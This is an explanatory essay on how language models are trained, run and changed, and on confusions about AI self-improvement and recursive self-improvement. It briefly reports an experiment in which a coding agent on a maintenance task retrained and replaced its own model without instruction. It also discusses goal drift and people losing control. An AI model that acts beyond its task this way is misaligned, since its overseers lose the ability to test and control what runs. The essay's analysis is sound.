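# Public Confusions About AI Self-Improvement and Their Effects on Policy

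## How a language model is built, changed and used

AI self-improvement loosely refers to processes in which AI systems help make AI systems better. People apply the term to a chatbot that remembers its user's name, to a company whose AI tools write part of its training software, and to recursive self-improvement, a process of disputed definition in which improved AI helps improve AI further. These processes carry different risks, so someone who mistakes one for another can end up too worried or not worried enough. Because lawmakers have begun to write rules on the subject, this confusion may also affect policy. Judging whether it does requires some knowledge of how engineers make AI systems and what happens when someone uses one.

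Most of the debate concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is to follow. Tokens are words or parts of words. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as a large set of numbers plus code that interprets them. Engineers set these numbers, called weights, by training the model rather than entering them by hand. They start and run training outside the model's ordinary use.

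### From code and data to weights

People first write the training code and gather text. The code defines the model's structure, feeds text through it, measures the error and changes the weights. A programmer can read this code line by line, like other ordinary software. The text comes from public websites, licensed collections, users, paid trainers and, increasingly, other models. OpenAI, for example, uses its own models to generate some of its training examples, known as synthetic data. AI output is therefore already used to make new AI, but as raw material that the training code processes like any other text.

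The longest stage is pretraining. The training code gives the model a passage and compares the model's prediction for the next word with the word that actually follows. OpenAI's example is the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early on, the predictions are close to random. After each comparison (in practice, after each batch of them) the code adjusts every weight by one rule:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

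The gradient is a slope that measures how fast the error would rise if the weight went up a little. Engineers choose the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The minus sign moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error.

A toy model with a single weight, w, shows the rule at work. Suppose only two words can fill the gap, "right" and "blue", and the probability of "right" is 1/(1 + e^−w), a standard formula for turning any number into a probability. Let the error be the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so that it is zero when the model gives the correct word a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Start with w = 0. Each word then has a probability of 0.5, and the error is 0.693. With this formula the gradient works out as the probability minus 1, which here is −0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1:

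new weight = 0 − 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.05

The probability of "right" rises from 0.5 to about 0.512, and the error drops to 0.668. A hundred such steps bring the probability to about 0.90. A real model has billions of weights, each with its own gradient, and the code updates all of them at once. Training it still requires a text with a known answer, a calculation of the error, and a program that replaces the old weights with the new ones. Without that program, the weights stay the same no matter how much text the model processes.

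Few companies publish the whole process of building a language model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents it for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in the United States. The team released the weights, training data, training code and logs as separate downloads. The larger model has 32 billion weights. Its initial pretraining, on 5.5 trillion tokens, took about nine and a half days on 512 specialised chips and then 35 days on 1,024. The whole run, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, took 56 days, and the team puts the cost of renting the chips at $2.75 million. That figure excludes the research needed to work out how to train the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that over 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, estimates that building a leading commercial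 system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Engineers then use supervised fine-tuning to train the model on a smaller set of worked examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In preference tuning, people (or a small model trained to predict what people like) compare responses, and the training code adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes many attempts at a maths problem or programming task, a program checks the results, and the training code makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source". It can make a rare good attempt common, but it has nothing to reward if no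 attempt succeeds.

The claim that "the AI taught itself" is closest to true of the reinforcement learning stage, where the model attempts problems and the training code uses those attempts to adjust it. But someone still has to choose the problems, supply a way to check the answers and start the run, and the software that changes the weights is separate from the model.

All these stages change the same set of numbers, the model's weights. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, objects to the common view that fine-tuning adds a removable filter to a neutral core. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, is censored both by filters and by training. In DeepSeek's own app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers on politically sensitive subjects. Someone who downloads the weights avoids those filters but still gets the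 censorship that training put in the weights. To remove it, independent groups have fine-tuned the model again or edited the weights directly.

### Running the finished model

Running a trained model to get output is called inference. The software feeds text to the model, which computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each pass uses the weights without changing them. This is also true of "reasoning" models, which generate long intermediate working before they answer. The working often improves the answer, but it is just more text for the next pass.

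People nearly always use a model inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that supplies instructions, tools and memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. When a model's output contains a request for a web search, the scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. An AI agent is a model and scaffold running in a loop, so that the model's output leads to actions and their results come back as text.

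Engineers can change a scaffold (the software around a model) in an afternoon, and the change can have a large effect. Lin cites a test of factual questions on which adding retrieval, the automatic fetching of relevant documents, improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0%. A user who notices that a chatbot has improved usually can't tell whether the company released new weights or rewrote the software around the old ones.

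### Where information sits

Such a system can store information in three places, and most confusion about what a chatbot "learns" or "remembers" comes from treating them as one.

| Place | What it holds | What an ordinary chat does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Patterns from the training data, in compressed and incomplete form | Nothing |
| Context | The text for one run: instructions, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents | Adds to it with every message |
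| External memory | Logs, user profiles, saved notes and files, all outside the model | May add or revise entries, depending on the product and its settings |

Suppose a user mentions on Monday that she is a vegetarian and on Friday, in a new chat, asks for a recipe. If the product saved a note on Monday, the scaffold can fetch it on Friday and place it in the context. The model then gives her a recipe for lentil stew instead of beef stew, even though its weights are the same. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a store of this kind, which draws on saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can correct or delete what the store holds, but nobody can delete one user's information from the weights in this way. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, because the two are separate records.

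Chats can also affect a model's weights more slowly, through later training. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. It does not do so by default for business and education accounts. A conversation can therefore be logged, added to a dataset and used to train a new version that reaches every user. A person who says "it learns from my chats" may be right that their chats change the model but wrong about how and when.

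Some people confuse the two routes. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), several participants thought the memory feature was a form of continued training. One asked whether it meant relabelling past chat data and putting it into the model. Participants who thought this tended to worry more about privacy, because they imagined their words becoming a permanent part of something that strangers also use. Interviews like these show that the belief exists and how people reason about it, but not how common it is.

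A system with fixed weights can still get better with use, and it is the opposite mistake to suppose that it can't. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan and Taylor (2026) gave two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, the same kinds of task over repeated trials. After each episode, their software distilled the feedback into written rules and stored them outside the model. Success rates started at the same level with and without this store, then rose as the store filled and stayed flat without it. No weights changed. Both researchers work for The Memory Company, so they have an interest in the result, but the mechanism is ordinary. *Memento-Skills* (2026) points out that if the weights are fixed, all adaptation has to come through the input. However, *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) shows that a system that pastes every past note into the context needs a longer context with each problem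 it solves. Fetching a limited number of relevant notes keeps the length bounded.

The agent in *Memento-Skills* retrieves a written skill, tries it on a task and then revises the skill based on the result. Self-modification means a system changing its own weights, scaffold or other working parts. By that definition, the model does not modify itself, but the system as a whole arguably does. Much of the public disagreement about whether today's AI "modifies itself" could come from some people meaning the model and others meaning the whole system.

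### When a word changes its meaning

Equivocation is the fallacy of using a word in one sense at one point in an argument and in another sense later on. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* turns on "the end of life", which means life's stopping in one premise and its purpose in the next, and so leads to the conclusion that death is happiness. An invented argument about chatbots has the same form:

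1. When a language model learns, its weights change.
2. The chatbot learned my name yesterday.
3. So the chatbot's weights changed yesterday.

Premise 1 is true if "learns" refers to training, and premise 2 is true if "learned" means that the product saved a note. The conclusion is false. It sounds alarming because a model that rewrites its own weights in every conversation would be very hard to test or control. The same word can also lead to false reassurance. An assistant can become more capable while its model's weights stay fixed, as Tablan and Taylor's rising success rates show. But someone who takes fixed weights to mean that the model learns nothing, and so cannot improve, could wrongly conclude that an assistant that passed its safety test in June will be no more capable in December.

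Using an ambiguous word is an equivocation only when someone draws a faulty inference from it. Engineers often use "learn" in both senses without drawing false conclusions, so a newspaper's or senator's use of an ambiguous word is weak evidence that anybody is confused.

A folk theory is an informal belief about how a technology works, often only partly stated, that guides what people think of it and do with it. Lin stresses that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the person who holds it, so researchers and policymakers have folk theories too. Lin also stresses that these theories usually start from something true. The interviewees who thought that memory was training held one such theory. A user with the opposite theory, that a chatbot forgets everything once the window closes, will overlook the logs and profiles where much of the privacy risk lies. Confusions can therefore lead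 people to overestimate or underestimate risk, and the technology alone does not show which effect is larger.

A policy can be good even if the argument for it is confused. The encyclopedia gives a related example, a personal attack in which opponents reject Thompson's plan for some wetlands because the police once arrested her for hunting without a licence, though the plan may be very good. A legislator might believe that chatbots retrain themselves overnight and therefore propose that companies repeat their safety tests at regular intervals after release. That reason is wrong, but the rule might still be worth having, since scaffolds and memory stores do change after release and companies do issue new weights. A rule should be judged on the reasons that bear on it, whether or not its sponsor has the technical details right.

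Finding out whether these confusions affect policy requires answering three separate questions. The first is whether people hold the confusion or only use an ambiguous word. The second is whether the confusion changes their risk perception, meaning how likely and how serious they judge a harm to be. A person can be wrong about where a chatbot keeps its notes without being more or less afraid of it. The third is whether the confusion reaches the text of rules. Staff, lawyers, lobbyists and outside experts are involved between a lawmaker's speech and a statute, and any of them may correct the mistake or add a new one.

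## Training, self-modification and the difference between code and weights

Most language models in use today neither train themselves nor rewrite their own source code, although people often picture AI self-improvement in one of these two ways. Each picture is close to the truth for some real systems. For every system, it helps to ask what changes (weights, scaffold, context or training code), who starts the change, whether it lasts, and whether it makes the next round of improvement go better.

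Researchers' own vocabulary makes it hard to tell what a system changes when it improves itself. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" lump together very different things. A model that corrects its own draft and an agent that rewrites its own software both count as "self-improving".

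### Who does the training

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017, is probably the most famous machine that "taught itself". *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go, but no human games to learn from. Its neural network started with random weights. For any board position, the network produced a probability for each move and a forecast of the result, on a scale where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win.

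The program then played against itself. Before each move, a search procedure used the network to simulate possible continuations, which gave a new set of move probabilities, π. At the end of the game, the rules supplied the true result, z. The training code adjusted the weights, θ, to reduce this error:

error = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad forecasts. If the network forecast 0.2 and its side went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The third, scaled by a small constant c, stops the weights from growing too large. The next games used the new weights, so better play produced better training games. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

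DeepMind's engineers, not the network itself, carried out AlphaZero's training. They wrote the search, the error formula and the code that updated the weights, and none of these changed during the run. They also started the run and supplied 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 to train the network. Training made AlphaZero better at chess but not at building chess programs. The engineers trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

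SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, comes closer to self-training, because the model writes its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 7 billion weights a short passage and asked it to list the passage's implications. Standard fine-tuning code then trained the model on the passage and the list, and the researchers tested it on questions about the passage without showing it the text again. They write the update as:

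θ′ ← SFT(θ, SE)

Here SE is the "self-edit", the text the model wrote, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which turns the old weights θ into new weights θ′. An outer loop has the model write several self-edits for each passage, then trains the model to write more like the one that leads to the best test score.

Without the passage, the original model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the raw passage barely helped (33.5%). Adding the model's own list of implications raised the score to 39.7%, and two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 47.0%. Lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, raised it to 46.3%. So the update works about as well with another model's text. The "self" in "self-edit" refers to the source of the training data, while separate code changes the weights in either case.

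The model had a little more control in a second experiment, on visual puzzles. It chose from a menu of ways to transform the examples, and it set training options such as the learning rate. With the outer loop, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% without it. But a configuration designed by people solved every puzzle. The test also had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right training. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes a system. SEAL allows only training data and settings, which go into a fixed update procedure.

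SEAL's changes persist in the weights, but they interfere with each other. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell. This problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, is one reason companies do not let a model update itself after every chat.

### Rewriting the software around a fixed model

A user who corrects a chatbot, or asks it to criticise and revise its own answer, changes only the context, not the model's weights. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount that changed from one revision to the next fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded their earlier answers. A single outside check in the third round led them to make larger changes again.

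In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that rewrites its own source code whenever it can prove that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible to find for real AI systems. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs with tests of whether a change helps.

Their system begins with one coding agent. The agent consists of a model with fixed weights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a scaffold written in the programming language Python, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round goes as follows:

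1. The software picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. The agent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The agent writes the feature into its own Python code, which creates a new agent.
4. The software tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A person can read the changes. One agent gained a tool that replaces specific text instead of the whole file, and another began making several attempts and picking the best.

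This system does rewrite its own code, and the changes help in the next round. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the edits, progress soon tapered off. But the code it rewrites is the scaffold, the Python files around the model, so the improvement could move to another model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% on SWE-bench with the best scaffold, against 19.0% with the original. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work, and the agents could not change the procedure that chose which of them to develop further. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a newer system, Live-SWE-Agent, that rewrites its tools while working on a task.

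Journalists sometimes describe this kind of research as AI experimenting with its own program code, as Schlak (2026) does in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article for the German magazine Der Spiegel. The description is accurate for a scaffold, but it will mislead readers who take "program code" to mean the whole AI.

AlphaEvolve changes neither its own weights nor its own scaffold. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent in which Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the models then build on the best ones. For each run, people write the instructions, supply a first version of the program and provide the scoring method, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. *SEIS* (2026) distinguishes systems that improve a program from systems that modify the improver. By that test,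 AlphaEvolve improves a program, while the Darwin Gödel Machine modifies the improver.

Sometimes, however, the program is part of the software that trains Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made that routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Since Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, an AI system had helped to train its own successors. The overall gain was small because the routine takes up only about a twentieth of the training time, as the two percentages imply. It would take 69 such savings to halve the training time. The saving also makes the next model cheaper rather than better, unless Google uses it for more training. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next AI chips, which could also speed up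 training.

### Why weights are not source code

Programmers write source code so that other people can read it. If a line limits an agent to three attempts, a programmer can see the limit and predict the effect of changing the 3 to a 5. Google DeepMind says one advantage of the code AlphaEvolve produces is that it is easy to interpret, debug and predict.

A language model's weights are billions of numbers in large grids. The number in row 4,051, column 212 of one grid might be 0.0173, and no comment explains what it is for. It slightly affects many different outputs, and any one ability depends on many such numbers. Reading the weights of a 27-billion-weight model at one number per second would take about 856 years, and the reader would still not know what the model could do.

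A model can't read its own weights just by running, either, because the chips use the weights to process the input without including them in it. Even at one token per weight, those 27 billion numbers would fill a million-token context 27,000 times over. Zweiger and colleagues say that putting the weights into the context is infeasible.

A model can still edit its own weights, as Jiajun Fan's team showed in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026). The team gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its weights and its graded answers to maths problems, and let it run itself. In *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, Faisal (2026) reports that the model compared the answers it had finished with those that had run out of tokens, found an internal "direction" that separated the two groups, and weakened that direction in its weights. Its accuracy then rose by 6.6 percentage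 points on 490 problems it had not seen, in a test the team had fixed in advance. A second, independent editing session also produced a significant improvement.

A direction is a pattern across the long lists of numbers that a model's layers pass to each other. A common way to weaken a direction is to subtract part of it from a layer's output. For example, with lists of two numbers instead of thousands, suppose a layer outputs (5, 0) and the unwanted direction is (0.6, 0.8). The amount of the direction in the output is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Halving that amount means subtracting 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2), which leaves (4.1, −1.2). Both numbers change, although the edit has a single purpose. To make the layer do this every time, an editor has to change nearly every weight in the grid that produces the list.

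The experiment therefore refutes the claim that a model can't change its own weights, but weights are still unlike source code. The model found the fault by running itself and comparing the results, as an outside researcher would. The edit Faisal describes targets one fault, answers that never finish, so it is weak evidence that a model could give itself a new ability this way.

The ability may grow, however. The team also had the model repair a deliberately damaged copy of itself, and Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the paper, notes that larger models were better at this. Downes quotes the paper's view that the wall between training and inference "is a limit of our tools". That seems right for this experiment, since the model could edit its weights only because researchers had given it tools that an ordinary chatbot does not have.

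### Systems that learn after release

Some systems do update their weights while in use. In test-time training, software adjusts the weights in response to the current question or session, and most of these updates last only for the session. One method turns the user's question into a small training task and fine-tunes the model on it before the model answers. Another periodically moves information from the model's context into its weights during a "sleep" phase. Chen and colleagues found 87 papers on such methods in a targeted search, and they think a range of slower and faster updates is replacing the division between training and inference.

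Continual learning has also reached commercial products that aren't chatbots. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec, which makes image-recognition software for factories, has added continual learning so that customers can adapt a model as their production changes. The statement that AI models stop learning once they are released therefore fairly describes most chatbots, but not all AI models.

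A model can change its weights without understanding them. It can copy the weights file, write some training examples, run ordinary fine-tuning code on the copy, test the result and replace the old file with the new one. This requires chips, training software, permission to use the weights and a way to put a new model into service. A chat window provides none of these, but a company that runs an open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own computers might leave all of them accessible to an agent. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes experiments in which a coding agent with a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model that powered it, although nobody had told it to train anything.

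Small updates are quick. In SEAL, each one took 30 to 45 seconds, including the test. Larger updates are harder, and Amazon researchers have tried to automate them. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run the post-training (the stages after pretraining) of a model with 30 billion weights. In each of four rounds, eight agents worked in parallel. One repeated the standard recipe to measure how much scores varied by chance, and seven tried different changes to the data or the training code. Another agent then used the results to revise the written plan for the next round.

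No person intervened between the initial setup and the final submission. The resulting model scored 0.86 in a public contest on logic puzzles, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and it ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries. But the result depended heavily on the training software, data pipeline and tests, which people had prepared and checked beforehand. The agents could not change the standard version of these or the basic rules of the search.

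Agents have done less well at post-training small models for a broader range of tasks. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports that the official versions of four small models averaged 29.2% on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, while the best agent raised the untrained models from 1.7% to only 3.3%. Training models to write code seems easier. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported an agent that brought one small model close to its official version's score of 68.9% on a coding test.

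| System | What changes | Who starts the change | Does it last? | Does the next round benefit? | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Weights | Engineers | Yes | Yes, better play gives better training games | Overtook Stockfish after 4 hours |
| Learning within a chat | Context | The user | Until the chat ends | Only within the chat | Self-criticism stalls without outside checks |
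| Chat memory | Notes outside the model | The user or the scaffold | Until someone deletes the note | Yes, if the scaffold fetches the right note | Success rates rose as a store of notes filled up |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Researchers start the run; the agent picks its edits | Yes | Yes, the improved agent makes later edits | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench |
| SEAL | Weights | Researchers' software; the model writes the data | Yes, with some forgetting | Yes, but with shrinking gains | 32.7% to 47.0% on questions about a passage |
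| AlphaEvolve | Training code | Engineers | Yes | Slightly, through cheaper training | 1% less training time for Gemini |
| Test-time training | Weights | Software, during use | Usually for one session | Usually not | Varies with the method |
| Self-rewriting (Fan's team) | Weights | Researchers start the session; the model picks its edits | Yes, if someone keeps the new weights | Gains compounded, according to Faisal | 6.6 points more on 490 maths problems |
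| A-Evolve-Training | Weights | Researchers start the campaign; agents launch each run | Yes | Through the written plan | 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry |

### Does it matter who changes the weights?

One objection is that a model that writes the training code, launches the run and deploys the result has effectively changed its successor, even though a separate program calculated the weights. Human engineers don't set weights by hand either, and nobody doubts that OpenAI's engineers made ChatGPT.

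The objection is right for some purposes. A safety test of the old weights may reveal little about the new ones, whoever launched the training run. The agent in Irregular's experiment did not need to understand its weights to replace its own model. A model can't read and rewrite itself the way a program can, but this distinction between training and self-modification is no reason to worry less about an agent that has weights, chips and a way to put a new model into service.

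But launching a training run gives much less control over the result than editing a program does. In later rounds of A-Evolve-Training, the agents trained models that reached record scores of 0.93 to 0.94 on their internal test, while the score in the outside contest stayed at 0.84 to 0.85. The system detected the gap and changed its plan, which Shi and colleagues regard as their most important result. Still, it had to run experiments to find out what its changes had done.

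This limit counts against the fear that a model could simply write whatever abilities or goals it liked into its successor. It also means that a training run can introduce faults that neither the model nor its makers intended. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a system's tests leave out something important, such as safety, repeated self-improvement could make the problem worse with each generation.

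Training runs also tend to be easier to notice and stop. Amazon's took weeks on clusters of expensive chips, whereas an agent can change its scaffold by editing a text file. This difference is shrinking, since small fine-tuning jobs and direct edits to weights need far less computing power. It still matters for large changes, which are the most likely to produce a much more capable model.

The objection is weakest when people use it to argue that improvement must now accelerate. For improvement to accelerate, each successor has to be better at making the next one, and it has to be used to make it. The model that A-Evolve-Training produced solves logic puzzles. It did not replace the agents that ran the campaign, and every round began from the same starting model and software that people had checked. What the agents learned carried over only in the written plan. SEAL meets both conditions,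 because each round makes the model better at writing its own training data and the next round uses that better model. But the gains shrank after two rounds.

People still choose the goal in nearly all of these systems. Schlak quotes the computer scientist Zitong Yang, who says that humans decide which part of the code an AI should improve and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. Chen and colleagues likewise found that in most of the work they surveyed, an automatic test scores each change while people check the outcomes. Their survey covers only published research, so the most advanced work inside AI companies may look different.

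## From AI-written code to recursive self-improvement

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the new code at Anthropic, its developer. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark, published that figure in June and set off a public argument about recursive self-improvement. People in that argument often slide from "AI writes most of the code" to "AI is building itself", and then to "progress will run away".

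Fortune (2026), for example, introduced the essay as a warning that AI may soon be able to improve itself without meaningful human involvement, and then gave the 80% figure. Anthropic itself makes this connection, writing that the trend, if it goes far enough and has enough computing power, points to an AI system that designs its own successor, though it adds that this is not inevitable. Treating the code share as one sign of a trend is a forecast, but it becomes an equivocation if "build" means "write the code" in the evidence and "do everything needed to produce a new model" in the conclusion.

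The slide runs together four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance: AI does some of the tasks in AI research | Records of what AI tools do in real projects | High scores on artificial tests |
| Automation: AI does nearly all the tasks | Whole projects, from the choice of question to the trained model, that AI completes without people | A large share of the code |
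| Feedback: what each round produces speeds up the next | A faster rate of improvement, after allowing for extra chips and staff | Researchers' impression that they work faster |
| Runaway growth: the speed-up keeps growing, with no limit in the near future | Gains that hold up over several rounds, and reasons to expect no bottleneck soon | One period of faster progress |

AI assistance can create a feedback loop long before AI research is automated. When AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, people still did nearly all the work, but the next model arrived slightly sooner or cost slightly less. Even full automation would not necessarily produce runaway growth, because a laboratory with no human researchers would still have to wait for chips.

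Good evidence on these claims is scarce. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the existing data are benchmark scores, which may not reflect how much real research AI has taken over. Benchmarks also don't show whether AI speeds up safety work as much as capabilities work, or whether people can still oversee research that moves faster. The paper proposes that companies and governments track these directly.

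### An old idea and a disputed term

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The argument doesn't require a machine to alter itself, because it could build a separate successor instead.

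Good's argument needs a premise he left unstated, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers stated this premise in 2010 and called it the proportionality thesis. If it is false, a machine twice as intelligent might be only slightly better at designing machines, and the series would peter out. Whether the thesis holds is still the central question about runaway growth.

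"Recursive self-improvement" originally meant something more specific. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used it in 2007 for the behaviour of a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. In 2008 Yudkowsky described an AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on. Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* quotes this description as "rewriting your own source code in RAM" (a computer's working memory). Such an AI would be improving the system that does the improving, so it would start its next improvement with a better mind, whereas a human researcher who designs a better computer still has the same brain.

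Later writers used the term more loosely. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions from about sixty years of work. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an early AI designs an improved version of itself, which could mean either editing itself or building a successor. A 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and co-workers uses the term for AI systems that become increasingly capable of designing and improving themselves. Most of the terms in Cunningham's collection appear only once. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that many writers use, but they define it differently.

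Clark has described two versions of recursive self-improvement. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor without people. In the "prosaic" version, AI companies see a compounding speed-up in their own productivity. The two can get mixed up even in coverage of one company. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that AI was contributing to faster AI research, and described that process as recursive self-improvement. A month later, Anthropic reserved the term for a system that can develop its successor fully autonomously, and said "We are not there yet". A reader of both could easily think that Anthropic had retracted a claim.

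*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI wrote of seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. This is compatible with Anthropic's "not there yet", because OpenAI could be describing a process that has begun and Anthropic a capability that does not exist yet.

One of Lermen's two reasons for not applying the term "recursive self-improvement" whenever AI automates AI research concerns speed. Suppose an AI's working memory is too small for difficult research. A system that understood its own workings could enlarge it. Today's systems lack that understanding, so an automated researcher might recognise the problem without knowing how to fix it. It would have to choose better data, adjust settings and improve training tasks, much as human researchers do. The model that edited its own weights is only a partial exception,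 because it had to study itself from the outside. Lermen therefore thinks an extremely fast takeoff is very likely with true self-rewriting but less certain with automated research.

Lermen's other reason concerns goals. An AI that understood how it stored its preferences might be able to keep them intact through each rewrite. An AI that trains a successor, like human developers, can't reliably give it the intended goals, and the goals could drift further with each generation. Lermen still expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially and thinks that either route, by default, ends with people losing control.

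The forum discussion *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* makes a similar distinction between "easy" self-improvement, in which AIs replace human AI researchers, and "hard" self-improvement, in which an AI changes its own architecture and keeps all its memories and goals. One commenter objects that the two are on a continuum. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already writes most of the code that improves Claude Code, and some people count this as an early, partial form of self-improvement. The commenter asks how far people would have to withdraw from the work before it fully counted.

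There are sound reasons to use the broad sense. Good's argument concerns machines that design better machines, whether or not they edit themselves. A definition that required a program to rewrite itself would miss what people worry about, because it would exclude a case where AI agents designed, trained and deployed a much more capable model every month.

But a very broad definition covers too much. Engineers have used software to design better chips for decades, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. The narrow sense also supports predictions about speed and goals that may not hold for automated research, so an argument that takes its predictions from Yudkowsky's scenario and its evidence from the share of Anthropic's code written by AI is unsound. The broad sense seems better for discussing risk, if it requires feedback and not just assistance. Anyone who uses it has to argue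 separately for how fast the process will go.

### Why ten times faster coding does not mean ten times faster research

Anthropic's figure measures the share of lines of code that Claude writes, not the amount of human work it has replaced. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer went from 100 lines a day to 800, and Claude wrote 80% of the 800. Claude would account for 640 lines, leaving 160, which is still more than the engineer produced before. Some of those 160 lines would come from other software, so engineers may not be typing more than they used to. But the example shows that AI can write most of a company's code largely by adding to the total.

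Even a real saving of time on coding speeds up research by a smaller factor. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole system, gives the size of the effect:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. If coding takes 40% of research time and becomes ten times faster, then:

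overall speed-up = 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) = 1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56

If AI makes coding ten times faster, a project that took 100 days, 40 of them for coding, now takes 64. Even if coding became instantaneous, the project would still take 60 days, so faster coding alone could make it at most about 1.67 times as fast. Anthropic reports this kind of bottleneck, with Claude producing code faster than people can review it.

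AI could make research more than 1.67 times faster, because it can also speed up work in the other 60 days. Suppose 30 of those days go to planning and analysis, and AI makes that work three times faster. The project then takes 4 + 10 + 30 = 44 days, an overall speed-up of about 2.3 times. The last 30 days might be spent waiting for experiments to finish on the company's chips, which faster thinking does not directly shorten.

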